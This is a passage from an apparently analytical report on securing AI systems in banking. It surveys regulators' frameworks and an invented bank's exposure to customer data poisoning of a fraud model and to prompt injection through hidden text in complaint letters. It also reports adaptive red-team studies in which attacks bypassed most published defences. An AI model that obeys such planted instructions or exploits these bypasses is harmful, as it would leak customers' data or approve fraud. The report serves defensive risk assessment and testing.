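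NIST accepted comments on the draft profile until 30 January 2026. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026), in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, report that participants at a January workshop discussed the need for consistent vocabulary, more specific guidance, and a profile that stays stable over time. NIST also updated them on the overlays, and it held three more online sessions in April and May. In November, the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments" and offered no draft later than December 2025. NIST has replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", on the page, even in "Generative SI", so a bank looking for advice on an ordinary fraud model might not think to search for the new term.

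On 19 November 2026, the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (which supervises banks and insurers) and the FCA published draft guidance on cyber risk in general. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026) explains that the draft creates no new rules and is deliberately technology-neutral. The regulators would expect banks, insurers, payment systems and some other firms to measure their defences against the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, a general set of security outcomes. The consultation closes on 26 February 2027, according to LBC's *Financial regulators clarify cyber resilience expectations as threats grow*.

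A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) reports that the regulators intend to use the final version when they supervise firms and enforce existing rules, and that it will probably help them judge whether senior managers took "reasonable steps". In an earlier case, the PRA found that a senior manager who had relied on a supplier's confirmations, which were partly statements of intent, had not taken reasonable steps. That finding should worry the many firms in the Bank and FCA's survey that relied on suppliers' assurances about AI.

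The draft would also make boards accountable for cyber governance. They should receive information on matters such as unpatched vulnerabilities, privileged access (accounts with special permissions) and suppliers' cyber risks. The forty accounts would not affect any of these measures, because the group exploits no software flaw, uses no special permissions and needs no supplier. The board's reports could therefore show no problems while the fraud model was learning to approve stolen cards.

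The regulators published a separate paper of "effective practices" on AI. It sets no supervisory expectations and is not part of the consultation, though they welcome comments and plan to update it. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) describes practices that mostly concern attacks made with AI. Because attackers may now exploit a flaw within hours or days, firms should monitor their systems continuously, starting with external-facing ones, and install updates automatically where they can. Firms that use AI for this work should check its findings, since an advanced model can give different results when it repeats an assessment.

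The regulators define an exposure more broadly than this advice suggests. Their definition includes any weakness an attacker could exploit, so the bank could count the fraud model's failure to stop a £450 gift-card purchase. But no supplier will issue an update to fix that failure, so the bank would have to retrain the model or add a rule about gift cards, and then check how many honest customers the change affects.

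### Adding security to an AI framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary, and it covers the responsible use of AI in general. It lists "secure and resilient" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, along with others such as fairness and explainability. It refers readers to the Cybersecurity Framework, among other tools, for help with cybersecurity, so a bank that starts with the AI framework will probably need both.

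In February 2026, the US Treasury released the voluntary Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* explains that it adapts NIST's framework to the operations, regulation and consumer protection duties of financial firms. The framework has 230 control objectives, each describing a result that a firm's controls should achieve. A firm first works out its stage of AI adoption, and firms at later stages have more objectives to meet. The Treasury also released a list of common definitions, which could help firms record AI failures consistently.

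The objectives that help against attacks may not all be about security. To stop the forty accounts, for instance, a bank needs good records of where its data came from, careful monitoring of the model and someone with the authority to delay retraining. If the bank gave its security team only the cybersecurity objectives, the team might never see the ones that matter most for this attack.

An organisation's stage of AI adoption is also a poor guide to the danger from any one system. Suppose one bank uses AI for 200 internal tasks, such as summarising meetings, while another has a single agent that issues refunds. The second bank has adopted far less AI, but instructions hidden in a customer's letter could trick its agent into issuing a fraudulent refund the same day. A bank can use its adoption stage to plan its overall programme, but it should assess each system's exposure separately.

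The Financial Stability Board (FSB) proposed 12 practices for financial institutions in June 2026 and took comments until 22 July. FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) presents them as a menu of options that is not intended to set an international standard. Practice 11 covers cyber risks and recommends including AI scenarios in tests and exercises, sharing information, and using AI tools for defence where appropriate. Practice 12 covers suppliers, including the danger of relying on too few of them.

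Several of the other practices are relevant to poisoning, but the forty accounts could get past them. Practice 7 recommends that training data be accurate, complete, reliable and secure. The group's payments really happened, and the bank recorded them correctly, so an ordinary check of the data would find nothing wrong. Practice 9 recommends testing and monitoring performance, but the poisoning would barely change the model's average accuracy. Practice 11 would help only if somebody at the bank had written a scenario about poisoning by customers.

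The FSB also recommends proportionality, so smaller institutions and less important uses may need only some of the practices. This keeps costs reasonable for small banks, but criminals may prefer banks with weaker controls. A model's importance can also change after the bank has assessed it, for example if staff begin to rely on an experimental tool, so the FSB recommends assessing risk at the start and again later.

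The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed supervisory guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Rating reliance helps firms assess the risk from attacks, because a wrong answer does more damage when nobody checks it. For critical sectors more broadly, NIST plans a critical infrastructure profile of its AI Risk Management Framework. Hospitals and energy companies already have the guidance on medical devices and industrial control described earlier.

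### What US supervisors have asked banks about agents

Supervisors can also examine banks' use of AI without publishing new guidance. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, October 2026), a Reuters report, says that the US Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had questioned large, mid-size and smaller banks about advanced AI. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and the agencies declined to comment.

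The questions reportedly centre on agents, particularly those that banks use in cybersecurity. Supervisors want to know what limits a bank places on its agents, how it monitors and approves their actions, and whether it can trace and audit their decisions. They also ask what stops an agent from exceeding its authority, whether people still take part in key decisions, and how the bank can shut an agent down. For now, the agencies are collecting information and are not telling banks what to do.

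The invented bank could give reassuring answers to most of these questions. Its complaints assistant can refund no more than £200, every action is logged, an employee starts each session, and the technology team can switch the assistant off. But none of these safeguards would stop a hidden paragraph in a PDF from making the assistant leak another customer's record. The question about approval comes closest to exposing the problem, because the bank would have to admit that nobody approves individual searches. A more direct question would be who outside the bank can write text that the assistant will process, and what the assistant could do if it followed instructions in that text.

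Supervisors in the euro area have reportedly asked banks to map where they and their suppliers use AI, and to make sure they can switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. That would help after many kinds of attack. But if a bank restarted a poisoned fraud model without changing it, the model would still approve the same stolen cards.

### Writing requirements specifically for AI security

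Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the clearest legal requirement to protect AI systems against these attacks. It requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning, tampered training components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. If a system continues to learn, developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will affect later inputs. Undetected fraud creates a similar problem for the bank's fraud model.

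The main difficulty for finance is that "high-risk" includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but specifically excludes those that detect financial fraud. If the invented bank operated in the EU, Article 15 would therefore apply to its personal loan model but probably not to its fraud model. It probably wouldn't apply to the complaints assistant either, unless the assistant made a decision covered by one of the Act's other categories. The EU had reasons to avoid burdening fraud detection, which protects customers, but criminals have an obvious motive to attack fraud models.

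The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported when the change took effect in July 2026 that the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Even then, companies and regulators will be able to disagree about what is "appropriate", because Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate. A lender whose model caught 60% of bad loans under attack might call that appropriate if the best alternative caught 50%.

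The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It sets binding rules on managing technology risks, reporting serious incidents, testing defences and supervising technology suppliers. These rules cover AI systems as part of a firm's technology, so they would help against an employee who changes a fraud-detection threshold or a criminal who disables a supplier's servers. However, they are general and do not list attacks on AI models.

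DORA also requires some larger firms to undergo tests in which specialists imitate real attackers. If the firm included its AI systems in the test, the specialists could try to fool a fraud model or plant instructions for an assistant. A test lasting a few months could not repeat the forty accounts' year-long scheme in full, so the firm would need to simulate it on a copy of the model.

ETSI, a European standards organisation, wrote the voluntary standard EN 304 223 specifically for AI security. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal, and it divides the work among developers, the organisations that run AI systems and those that control the data. The standard requires developers and operators to consider AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning, membership inference and the reconstruction of training data. Where outsiders can query a model, it suggests limiting how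 often they can do so to make the model harder to copy.

This is closer to the detail a bank needs, but a bank that buys a model with a certificate of compliance would still have to examine how it uses the model. The developer can check its training data and publish digital fingerprints of the model, but it can't know which accounts are linked at the invented bank, or whether someone who files a complaint should see another customer's record.

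The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes lists of common security problems for developers. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models begins with prompt injection and also includes leaks of sensitive information, supply chain weaknesses, data and model poisoning, agents with too much freedom to act, and uncontrolled use of computing power. A separate list for machine learning covers altered inputs, membership inference and model theft, so a bank with both a fraud model and an AI assistant needs both lists.

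OWASP's lists are good prompts for discussion, but they don't establish who at a bank is responsible or how much risk is acceptable. The December 2025 draft of NIST's profile tries to connect the lists to these decisions by putting references beside each outcome, but the connections are loose so far. In the Secure area, the first eight outcomes all refer to the same OWASP entry on supply chains, which would not lead a reader to data poisoning by a bank's own customers. The draft describes its references as examples and invites readers to suggest more.

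### Which attacks the documents cover

The documents differ widely in legal force and in how finished they are:

| Document | Legal force | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| UK cyber guidance | Supervisory guidance on existing rules | Draft, open until 26 February 2027 |
| UK effective practices on AI | None, and sets no expectations | Published November 2026 |
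| Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Published February 2026 |
| FSB's sound practices | Voluntary | Consultation report, June 2026 |
| MAS guidelines | Supervisory guidance | Proposed November 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law | Passed, with high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| DORA | Law | In application since January 2025 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard | Final |
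| OWASP lists | Voluntary | Published and revised from time to time |

The next table shows how five of the frameworks cover the attacks. "Named" means the text mentions the attack or clearly describes it. "Partly" means it covers some forms of the attack or a wider group that includes it. "General" means the bank would have to rely on a broad duty, such as protecting its systems and data.

| Attack | UK draft guidance and DORA | AI Act, Article 15 | ETSI EN 304 223 | OWASP's language-model list |
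|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | General | Named | Named | Named |
| Model tampering | General | Partly | Named | Named |
| Adversarial inputs to a fraud model | General | Named | Named | On the separate list |
| Prompt injection | General | Partly | Named | Named |
| Model extraction | General | Partly | Named | Named |
| Membership inference | General | Partly | Named | Partly |
| Overloading the service | General | General | General | Named |

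NIST's profile, the Treasury's framework and the FSB's practices don't fit this table well because they are organised around an institution's tasks, and one attack can involve several tasks. Poisoning, for example, involves the FSB's practices on data, performance and cyber risk.

A "general" duty can be enough against some attacks. Banks have long experience of keeping services running and controlling who may change a file, and these controls help against overload and model tampering. They help much less when an outsider uses the system in a permitted way, as in the examples of the forty accounts and the thief with five cards.

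Several frameworks can name an attack without any of them requiring a particular organization to defend against it. Poisoning of an EU bank's fraud model is an example. Article 15 names data poisoning but applies only to high-risk systems, a category that excludes fraud detection. DORA binds the bank but doesn't name the attack. The ETSI standard and the OWASP list name it but are voluntary. So no binding text specifically requires the bank to protect its fraud model against poisoning, although several documents discuss the attack.

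### The gap between model validators and security teams

Large banks already employ people to validate their models and monitor them for error and misuse, a practice called model risk management. In guidance from 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC attributed model risk mainly to fundamental errors in a model and to people using it incorrectly or for the wrong purpose. An attack can look like either problem, but validators who expect honest mistakes have little reason to suspect that someone chose the data to deceive them.

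Security teams expect attackers, but they mostly look for intruders. They check for stolen passwords, malicious software and unusual access, and may treat a model as another file to protect. If the file's digital fingerprint is unchanged and only authorised staff have opened it, the security team has no obvious reason to investigate the model's decisions.

Suppose the bank sees 5,000 card frauds in a month and its model normally catches 4,500, or 90%. Data from the forty accounts causes the next version to miss another 100, which lowers the rate to 88%. The bank's validators approve the model because they accept any rate above 87%, and the security team finds no intrusion. Both teams have followed their procedures correctly, but the group can now start spending from stolen cards.

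The bank may still have enough evidence to catch them. The validators can see that scores for one odd pattern of payments have fallen from 0.98 to 0.28 since the last version of the model. The security or fraud team may know that the accounts behind most of those payments share devices or sent each other money. Neither fact is alarming alone, because fraud patterns change and families share devices. Together they would justify delaying the new model while somebody investigates.

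Each team's usual remedy can also make things worse. Validators who mistake the attack for drift may retrain the model on more recent data, which contains more of the group's payments. A security team that suspects tampering may restore last quarter's model, which could already be poisoned.

The frameworks do little to bring the teams together. Megas and colleagues limit their profile to cybersecurity, so it offers little help with an attack that first looks like a loss of accuracy. They recommend cooperation between legal, technical, purchasing and governance staff, but for the Secure area they give that outcome the lowest of their three priorities and no special advice. The opening chapter of the UK draft relates cyber risk to operational resilience, operational risk and third-party risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, whose summary doesn't mention model risk. The FSB puts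 performance and cyber risk in separate practices, which is sensible for a list but could encourage a bank to assign them to separate departments.

The bank could keep the two departments separate and require validators to find out who supplied the relevant records before retraining a model whose errors have increased sharply in one small group of payments. This would take time, and most cases would have an innocent explanation, so the bank could limit the work to patterns that might cause large losses. It would also need to give someone the power to hold back a new model while the two teams compare what they know.

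### Existing rules or new ones?

UK authorities mostly favour using existing rules. In 2024, the Bank of England told the government that its regulatory framework had proved "well equipped" to capture regulated firms' use of AI. The FCA-commissioned Mills Review concluded in July 2026 that the FCA's rules remain fit for purpose, according to Travers Smith's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee in October that his priority was to make full use of existing powers, Legal 500 reports.

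One good argument for this approach is that a broad duty doesn't go out of date. A law written in 2020 that listed every known attack would have left out prompt injection. Article 15, which the EU adopted in 2024, still doesn't mention it by name, though a court might decide that planted text counts as an input designed to cause a mistake. Specific laws can also be slow to take effect, as the delay to the high-risk duties shows.

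Existing rules also make a bank responsible for the result, whatever the cause. If a bank must refund every customer whose stolen card its model accepts, it has a financial reason to prevent data poisoning even if no regulator has mentioned that threat. The bank also knows its own systems better than a lawmaker does and can choose the cheapest defence that works. A mandatory test could lead banks to prepare for that test and neglect the attacks it omits. For example, a lender could pass a test based on an older gradient attack but remain vulnerable to a newer one.

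Holding a company responsible for losses works only when somebody notices them. A bank pays for a disputed card payment, but it may never pay for a membership inference attack, because the customer doesn't know that it happened. Companies also need expertise to meet a broad duty. A large bank can employ people who know that 1,000 ordinary-looking payments might change a model, but a small bank that reads "protect the integrity of your data" will probably think of passwords and backups.

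The spread of agents may further weaken the case for existing rules. According to Travers Smith, a law firm that welcomes the FCA's restraint, the Mills Review found the rules broadly adequate where a person operates the AI, works alongside it or makes the decision. Governance becomes harder once people only approve what an AI system proposes. The coding-agent study described earlier suggests that a bank could formally comply with a rule requiring human approval even if the person approving has stopped paying attention. The UK regulators' paper on AI practices sets a better test, that human oversight should be "capable of changing outcomes", but firms are not required to meet it.

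Much of the disagreement is about whether laws or guidance should name the attacks. The list needs frequent changes, so it fits better in guidance, which supervisors can revise more easily than a law can be amended. The FCA took a step in this direction on 19 October 2026, when it published examples of good and poor practice from firms' AI tests. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, told firms to stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure. The advice leaves open whether a stress test should include a deliberate attack.

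A bank needs both supervisory expectations and details specific to AI, but the UK's November documents provide them separately. The draft guidance will influence supervision and enforcement but deliberately doesn't cover particular technologies, while the paper on AI is specific and easy to update but sets no expectations. The regulators could connect them without a new law by adding to the guidance an expectation that firms consider deliberate attacks on their important models, and by keeping a current list of those attacks in the AI paper. A small bank would then know what to look for, and its supervisor could ask to see what it had done about each attack.

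## How can tests show whether a defence works?

A bank that follows the FCA's advice to stress-test its AI systems might report that 300 attacks on its complaints assistant failed. Perhaps the assistant is hard to attack, or perhaps the testers used old attacks that it had already learned to refuse. Nobody can tell unless the bank states what the testers were trying to do and what they had to work with:

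| What to state | Example for the complaints assistant |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get another customer's address into a reply |
| Knowledge | The assistant's instructions and filters, but not the model's parameters |
| Access | Can email complaints with attachments, and sees the replies |
| Number of tries | 300 complaints |
| Budget | Two specialists for ten days, and £5,000 of computing |
| Version | The exact model, instructions, filters and permissions in use on the day |

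Changing any one of these can change the result. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 4.7% figure to a bank, even though the bank's attackers can try as often as they like.

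Testers also need to run the same attacks without the defence. In the part of Narisetty and colleagues' tests that simulated office work, no attack succeeded even against an undefended agent, so that part couldn't show whether the defence helped.

### Why a list of old attacks overstates safety

Many developers use a static test, which tries a fixed list of published attacks against a defence. This can make the defence look stronger than it is, because the developers may have designed it around the same list and a real attacker who fails will try something else. In an adaptive test, attackers know how the defence works and change their approach after each failure.

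*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports adaptive tests of 12 defences by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In one method, a program wrote many versions of a planted text, tried them on the defended system, and built new versions from those that came closest to working. In another, a language model learned by trial and error to write better attacks. More than 500 people also took part in an attack competition.

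Most of the defences had success rates near zero in their developers' own tests. The adaptive attacks did far better:

| Type of defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra wording in the model's instructions | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, above 95%; RPO, 98% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ and Circuit Breakers, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, above 90%; PIGuard, 71% |
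| A hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, bypassed in every case; MELON, 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly guard against jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a model's restrictions. The other ten defences mainly guard against prompt injection. Static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

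The detectors failed partly because many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office procedures, so a stricter detector would also have blocked a lot of harmless mail.

These percentages don't predict how often criminals would succeed against a bank. The researchers gave their programs plenty of computing power, and the program attacking the detectors received a confidence score after each try. A criminal who emails the complaints team sees only the reply. But the people in the competition also had limited information, and as a group they succeeded in every case the researchers evaluated. On a smaller set of scenarios used to compare people with the search program, the program succeeded 69% of the time and the people 100%. A bank that tests only with automated attacks could therefore miss weaknesses that a person would find.

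Nasr and colleagues conclude that tests can never prove a defence robust. At best, tests can show that people tried as hard as they could to break it and failed. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared seven of the same defences on one small model and likewise found that a defence chosen for its results on static tests can fail once attackers adapt.

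### Defences that have held up so far

Some defences have survived adaptive tests since then, mostly those that work outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defended set-ups against an automated attacker, which made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is easiest when the secret is a fixed string, such as a password. The complaints assistant would be harder to protect, because an address that belongs in one customer's reply would be a leak in another's.

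Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against rules. Attacks on a small open model succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent. The standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time with Progent in place, and an attack designed to trick the language model that writes Progent's rules succeeded 2.6% of the time. An attack made for a particular defence should succeed more often than a standard one, so the lower figure suggests that the tailored attack was weak. The researchers think the wording meant to fool the rule-writing model also made the text less persuasive to the agent. They used one attack template of this kind, and their company builds security tools based on the same approach. Progent also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

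An attack can also fail because the attack program isn't working. *RAISED* (2026) tested its own defence against an attack program that learns from its successes. In most set-ups the program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from, and the paper does not count its failure as evidence that the defence is robust. Before testing a defence, testers should check that their attack can beat an undefended system.

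Some models have become much harder to fool. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 100 simulated tasks, with teams of AI agents making up to 320 attempts to attack each one. When Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both attacker and target, it resisted on 87% of the tasks for 150 attempts, but on only 66% for 320. Three models whose parameters anyone can download, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted on 1%. The planted instructions asked for mostly harmless actions unrelated to the task, and a model might be more suspicious of a request to steal money.

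### What 300 failures prove

Suppose every attack has the same chance p of success, independent of the others. The chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and the bound is about 3/n. After 30 failed attacks and no successes, the true success rate could still be about 10%. After 300 it could be about 1%, and after 3,000 about 0.1%. At a rate of 1%, an average of three in another 300 attacks would succeed.

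The tries are rarely independent. If the bank's testers wrote 30 different complaints and sent each one ten times, they made 300 tries but tested only 30 wordings. If the wording largely determines whether an attack works, the bound is closer to 10% than 1%.

The success rate over many tries is also hard to predict from the rate for a single try. If the attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 had been independent and equally likely to work, the success rate after a hundred tries would have been 99%, not 63%. The reported rate was probably lower because almost no attempts worked in some scenarios. Testers should therefore report how the success rate rises with the number of tries.

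The bound applies only to the kind of attack that the testers used, so it does not hold against an attacker who learns. In the earlier example, if testers had tried 300 gift-card purchases of between £500 and £1,000, the bank would have refused them all. The 1% bound would be correct for purchases of that size, but the thief with five cards still found the £450 limit.

The same thing happened in the experiments by Kurakin and colleagues. In one comparison, three weaker Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon on 100 tasks, with 150 tries at each, and never succeeded. By the 3/n rule, attackers of that kind should succeed on no more than about 3% of similar tasks. When Argon was the attacker, it succeeded on 13% of the tasks.

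NIST guidance from February 2026 makes a related distinction between a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on similar questions in general. The two can differ, and each needs its own calculation (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). Security tests have a further problem because an attacker will look for the most damaging question instead of a typical one.

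### Testing the model and the whole service

A test of the model alone shows how often it follows planted instructions, but the harm also depends on the rest of the service. Suppose the complaints assistant's model follows 10 out of 100 planted instructions to look up another customer. If the assistant's account can open only the complainant's own records, none of those ten attacks exposes another customer's data. But a service can still be insecure when its model passes its tests, for example if a new filter stops working or an employee approves every refund without reading the complaint.

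Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium recommended testing both the whole system and its parts, because suppliers can update models independently, according to the Bank's minutes of a June 2026 meeting. In the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants from regulated firms also wanted more emphasis on what the whole system does. They found that the usual way of validating a model, by understanding how it turns inputs into outputs, doesn't work well for complex AI.

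Testing only the whole service has a weakness too. If the model refuses all 300 attacks, the permissions behind it are never tested, and the bank won't know whether they work. To avoid this, the testers can replace the model with a program that deliberately makes harmful requests. They can then check whether the records system blocks them, how long the security team takes to notice, and whether anyone on duty knows how to switch the assistant off.

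Kurakin and colleagues also attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash as part of Google's cloud service, with the protections outside the model switched on. Their attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios with up to 25 tries, while an older public attack succeeded in 2. Attacks on the model succeeded far more often in their main tests, where those protections were off, but the tasks and the number of tries were also different, so the gap doesn't measure how much the protections helped.

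### NIST's drafts on testing

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) describes a four-stage process that an organisation uses to design its own assessment of any kind of AI system, from statistical models to agents. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to what the organisation wants to measure. For example, the bank might run a two-week attack on the complaints assistant as an event and collect data on leaked records, wrongful refunds and the time staff took to respond.

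Comments on the draft closed on 6 October. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, thinks the draft should be useful to leaders who rely on checklists. But its flexibility lets the organisation's own objectives determine what is assessed, so a bank that wants to know only whether its assistant saves time could follow the method without ever attacking the assistant.

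NIST has two other drafts on testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces one on automated tests of language models and agents, and acknowledges that consistent practices for evaluating AI are only beginning to emerge. The other, a proposal for a formal standard on AI testing, was still an outline in July 2026, and NIST doesn't plan for it to focus on specific test methods. None of these documents sets a pass mark that a bank could use to judge whether its AI system resists attacks.

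### Adding AI to a threat-led penetration test

DORA requires some larger firms to undergo simulated attacks called threat-led penetration tests. These tests target a firm's working systems and draw on intelligence about who is likely to attack it. MyBusinessFuture's *DORA Threat-Led-Penetration-Tests Q1 2026* reports that gathering this intelligence caused the main delays in the first tests. National and European authorities supervise the tests, which take place every three years, according to the consultancy iason (2025).

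If the invented bank had to run such a test, it could let the testers attack its card approval and complaints services, among others. It would then need intelligence about criminals who might target its models. It may have to ask for this specifically, since official warnings tend to concern attacks made with AI rather than attacks on AI. An example is *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), addressed to the heads of large euro-area banks.

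Only a few managers would know about the exercise, so it would also show whether staff noticed the planted instructions or the testers' card payments. To protect customers, the bank could create fake records for the testers to steal and agree with them in advance when they must stop. It would also have to keep the test payments out of its next set of training data, or the exercise could poison the fraud model.

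The test should also cover recovery. The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance* (2026) reports that the UK's draft cyber guidance would expect firms to be able to rebuild critical systems without relying on backups that an attacker may have compromised. The bank could practise this by rebuilding its fraud model as if the last four quarterly versions were all poisoned.

### When a supplier hosts the model

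A bank that rents a model usually can't examine the model's parameters or training data. It can still attack its own service through the emails, documents and payments that a criminal would use, and check the permissions and filters it controls. It should get the supplier's agreement first, because the supplier might mistake the test for a real attack and block the bank's account.

For the rest, the bank depends on the supplier's tests. It should ask for the details in the table at the start of this section and whether the supplier tested the model alone or with its usual protections. It needs the number of tries because a success rate is of little use without it.

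Suppliers can also change a model after the bank has tested it. Members of the AI Consortium said at its February meeting that firms may have limited control over such changes, which often come at short notice, according to the Bank of England. Rerunning a fixed list of old attacks can help the bank notice them. If the assistant normally resists 196 out of 200 attacks and then resists only 170, something has probably changed, even if the supplier hasn't announced it. The bank could also negotiate the right to stay on the old version until it has tested the new one.

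Under the UK's draft guidance, firms would be expected to test whether they can recover when a supplier's service is compromised, degraded or unavailable, according to A&O Shearman. The complaints team could test this by answering letters for a day without the assistant.

### When to test again

The fraud model goes through 12 versions in the three years between threat-led tests, so the bank needs smaller tests in between. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA criticised firms that didn't adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, and that it wants continuous checks on agents. The bank could decide in advance which changes call for which tests:

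| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates the language model | Planted instructions against the whole assistant |
| The assistant gets a new tool or permission | Attempts to misuse that tool or permission |
| The assistant starts using a new source of documents | Instructions and false facts planted in that source |
| The bank retrains the fraud model | Altered payments, and patterns whose scores have fallen sharply |
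| The bank moves the 0.7 threshold | Purchases that score just below the new limit |
| Attackers get better tools | A new adaptive test, even if the bank has changed nothing |

A test's result also depends on which model the attacker uses, which is easy to overlook. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attacks on 73% of tasks when the attacker was another copy of the same model, but on 34% when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon. A bank using Gemini 3.8 Flash would have become easier to attack once criminals got access to Gemini 4 Argon.

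A full adaptive test after every small change would cost too much. The bank could run automated attacks after each update and have its specialists run the full test only when a change gives an attacker a new way in or more to steal.

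## How can likelihood and loss be estimated with few recorded incidents?

Suppose a test finds that 2% of disguised payments get past the example bank's fraud model, and a supplier offers a better defence for £50,000 a year. To decide whether to buy it, the directors also need to know how many criminals will try and how much each success will cost the bank.

### Attempts, successes and losses

The simplest estimate multiplies three quantities:

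expected loss per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

Laboratory results help estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, but not how often attackers will try or how much money the bank would lose, because researchers choose how many attacks to run and nobody loses money when one works. For card fraud, the bank can estimate the number of attempts and the losses from its own records of refused payments and refunds. It has no such records for a new system like the complaints assistant, and public incident reports are too incomplete to replace them.

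The bank also has to count attempts the way the test did. In the tests of Claude Opus 4.5 described earlier, attackers who had 100 tries succeeded at least once 63% of the time. If 20 criminals each send the bank 100 emails, about 13 of the criminals would succeed. Applying the 63% to each of the 2,000 emails would wrongly give 1,260 successes.

For some attacks, the first success does most of the harm, for example if it leaks the whole customer database. The bank then needs the chance of at least one success. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so:

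chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is about 63%.

The result depends heavily on whether the attacks are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the assistant has a weakness that lets every attack through, and that otherwise it resists them all. A single attack still has a 1% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds is also only 1%. The bank is therefore much less likely to suffer a leak than if the attacks were independent, but if the weakness exists, all 100 attacks will cause leaks.

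### When a method spreads

In an ordinary year, criminals make 2,000 attempts to fool the fraud model. 2% succeed, at an average cost of £1,500. There is also a 10% chance each year that somebody finds a reusable method and shares it, which leads to 3,000 further attempts with a much higher success rate:

| | Ordinary fraud | A method spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Success rate | 2% | 40% |
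| Successes | 40 | 1,200 |
| Loss at £1,500 each | £60,000 | £1.8 million |
| Chance in a given year | Nearly certain | 10% |
| Addition to the expected yearly loss | £60,000 | £180,000 |

The expected loss is £240,000 a year, three-quarters of it from an event that probably won't happen this year. Even if correct, this average could mislead the bank, which loses about £60,000 in nine years out of ten and £1.86 million in the other. £240,000 is the cost of 160 successful frauds, and if those were independent, the yearly loss would be between about £200,000 and £280,000 in 95% of years. Because similar frauds can come in a sudden run, the bank needs a way to detect one and enough money set aside to survive it.

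The three quantities also affect one another, because criminals copy what works. Over ten typical years, the bank faces an average of 2,300 attempts a year, and the ten yearly success rates average 4.3%. Multiplying these averages by £1,500 gives £148,000, which understates the average yearly loss because the extra attempts come in the same year as the high success rate.

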